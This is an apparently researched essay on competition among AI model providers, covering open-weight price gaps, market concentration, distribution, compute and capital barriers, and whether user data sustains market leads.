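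When competitors trail by only a few months, a leader has limited time to charge extra for improvements it gained from its users' data. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same test scores. Many companies can run the same open-weight model, so they undercut one another on price. In late 2025, at least ten companies were selling access to each of 14 such models.

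Few large customers have switched to open models. Menlo Ventures estimates that these models accounted for 19% of companies' model use in 2026, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. If use is measured in tokens, companies paid less than a fifth as much per token for open models as for closed ones. Most companies evidently think the best closed models are worth several times the price, at least for their most important work.

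Prices of closed models have fallen too, though mainly for a given level of quality. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, according to Demirer and colleagues. The average price customers paid per token barely changed during 2025, because they kept moving to better models. According to Anthropic's IPO filing, customers' cost per task fell 40% from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Kharazian found that the average price per token on Ramp fell 21% in a single month that autumn.

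The spread of market shares also points to competition. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the index for the market for running language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, equivalent to going from about two equal firms to nearly five.

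Market share is more concentrated within individual uses of AI than across the whole market. On OpenRouter, the concentration index was near 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming. This could happen if companies learned from users in one field at a time. But translation customers also paid some of the lowest prices and chose some of the weakest models, so a single cheap model may have been good enough for most of them.

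### Reach, computing power and money

Where leads have lasted, user data is not the only possible explanation. Distribution is the most obvious alternative for consumer products. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, its personal agent, in about six weeks (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Meta can offer Muse to people who already use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Google can offer Gemini on Android phones and in its search engine, which may explain why Gemini gained consumers while it was losing developers.

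Distribution doesn't guarantee success, and a company can succeed without it. People who open an account don't necessarily use the product every week. If the estimates are right, ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users about seven times as fast as Muse has been adding accounts, although ChatGPT's figure is worldwide. OpenAI had no existing consumer product to promote ChatGPT with. Anthropic barely advertises, and only 0.46% of Claude's web visits came from paid traffic in a year when visits rose 540%, according to Similarweb (Rijo 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*).

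OpenAI describes its advantage as a "powerful flywheel" in which consumers who know ChatGPT bring it into their workplaces. This loop depends on familiarity, so it would work even if OpenAI never trained on users' conversations. It has not been strong enough to hold off a rival with a better product for programmers. OpenAI's share of Ramp's business customers fell by more than three percentage points between January and April 2026, while ChatGPT was approaching a billion users.

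Most companies lack the computing power and capital to compete to build the best model. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised about $141 billion and committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Demirer and colleagues counted 75 companies with open-weight models on OpenRouter by December 2025, but only 10 with closed models, and the closed count had not changed since April.

This barrier protects the small group of leaders from everyone else, but not from each other. In Farboodi and colleagues' 2019 model, small firms can overtake larger ones only if they can pay for their early losses, and investors have given a few AI companies more than enough money to do that. Kharazian credits an "immense compute advantage" for part of the recent growth of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), whose share of Ramp's businesses rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October 2026. But money is not enough on its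 own, since Amazon can afford as much computing power as almost anyone, and Raschka put its best open-weight model about six months behind the leaders.

Revenue can now pay for more of this computing. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, which gives it a feedback loop through revenue instead of user data. But it first caught up with OpenAI using investors' money, when it had few customers.

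Data from all users is probably a minor cause of ChatGPT's lead among consumers, since it has not given OpenAI a visibly better model. Habit and an early start fit the evidence better. In Allcott and colleagues' search experiment, many people stayed with the engine they had last used, and chatbot users may do the same. ChatGPT's memory of each user is harder to rule out as a cause, because within-user learning makes people stay without raising a model's test scores.

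Retention figures are not yet enough to distinguish between these explanations. Rijo reports that 45% of Claude's new users were still using it after six months, up from 25%. Claude began to remember earlier conversations over this period, which may have contributed. But the models also improved a great deal, and people who chose Claude in 2026 may have had more work for it than those who tried it out of curiosity in 2025.

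### What four years can't settle

Fast growth has made it easy for newcomers to gain share without taking customers from anyone, but growth is now slowing among Ramp's businesses. In October 2026, their total spending on AI rose 1.65% from the month before, and spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to its models being less impressive than OpenAI's for a time, which suggests that customers still respond to quality. If the market stops growing, companies can gain only by winning each other's customers, and it will become clearer how strongly customers are tied to their current providers.

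A few buyers could shift market shares substantially. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. Most of these businesses are venture-backed technology and finance companies, which can afford to test every new model and so may switch more readily than an insurance company or a school.

Analysts also have trouble deciding what belongs in the market. Graphite used to compare AI use for search with search engine use, but dropped the comparison from its latest report because it could no longer make it reliably (Southern (2026), in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*). Google now answers many searches with AI. If those answers counted as chatbot use, Google would look much closer to ChatGPT, or ahead of it.

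User data may become more valuable as people give AI systems longer jobs. Menlo Ventures reports that agents now generate 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, with most of the growth coming since February 2026. No company has had many records of such jobs for more than a year, so any advantage from them would barely show in market shares yet.

If one company does pull ahead in the next few years, data will be only one possible explanation. By Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic told investors that it plans to have AI improve AI and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company whose models do more of its research could improve faster than the others, and that loop depends more on strong models and computing power than on customers.
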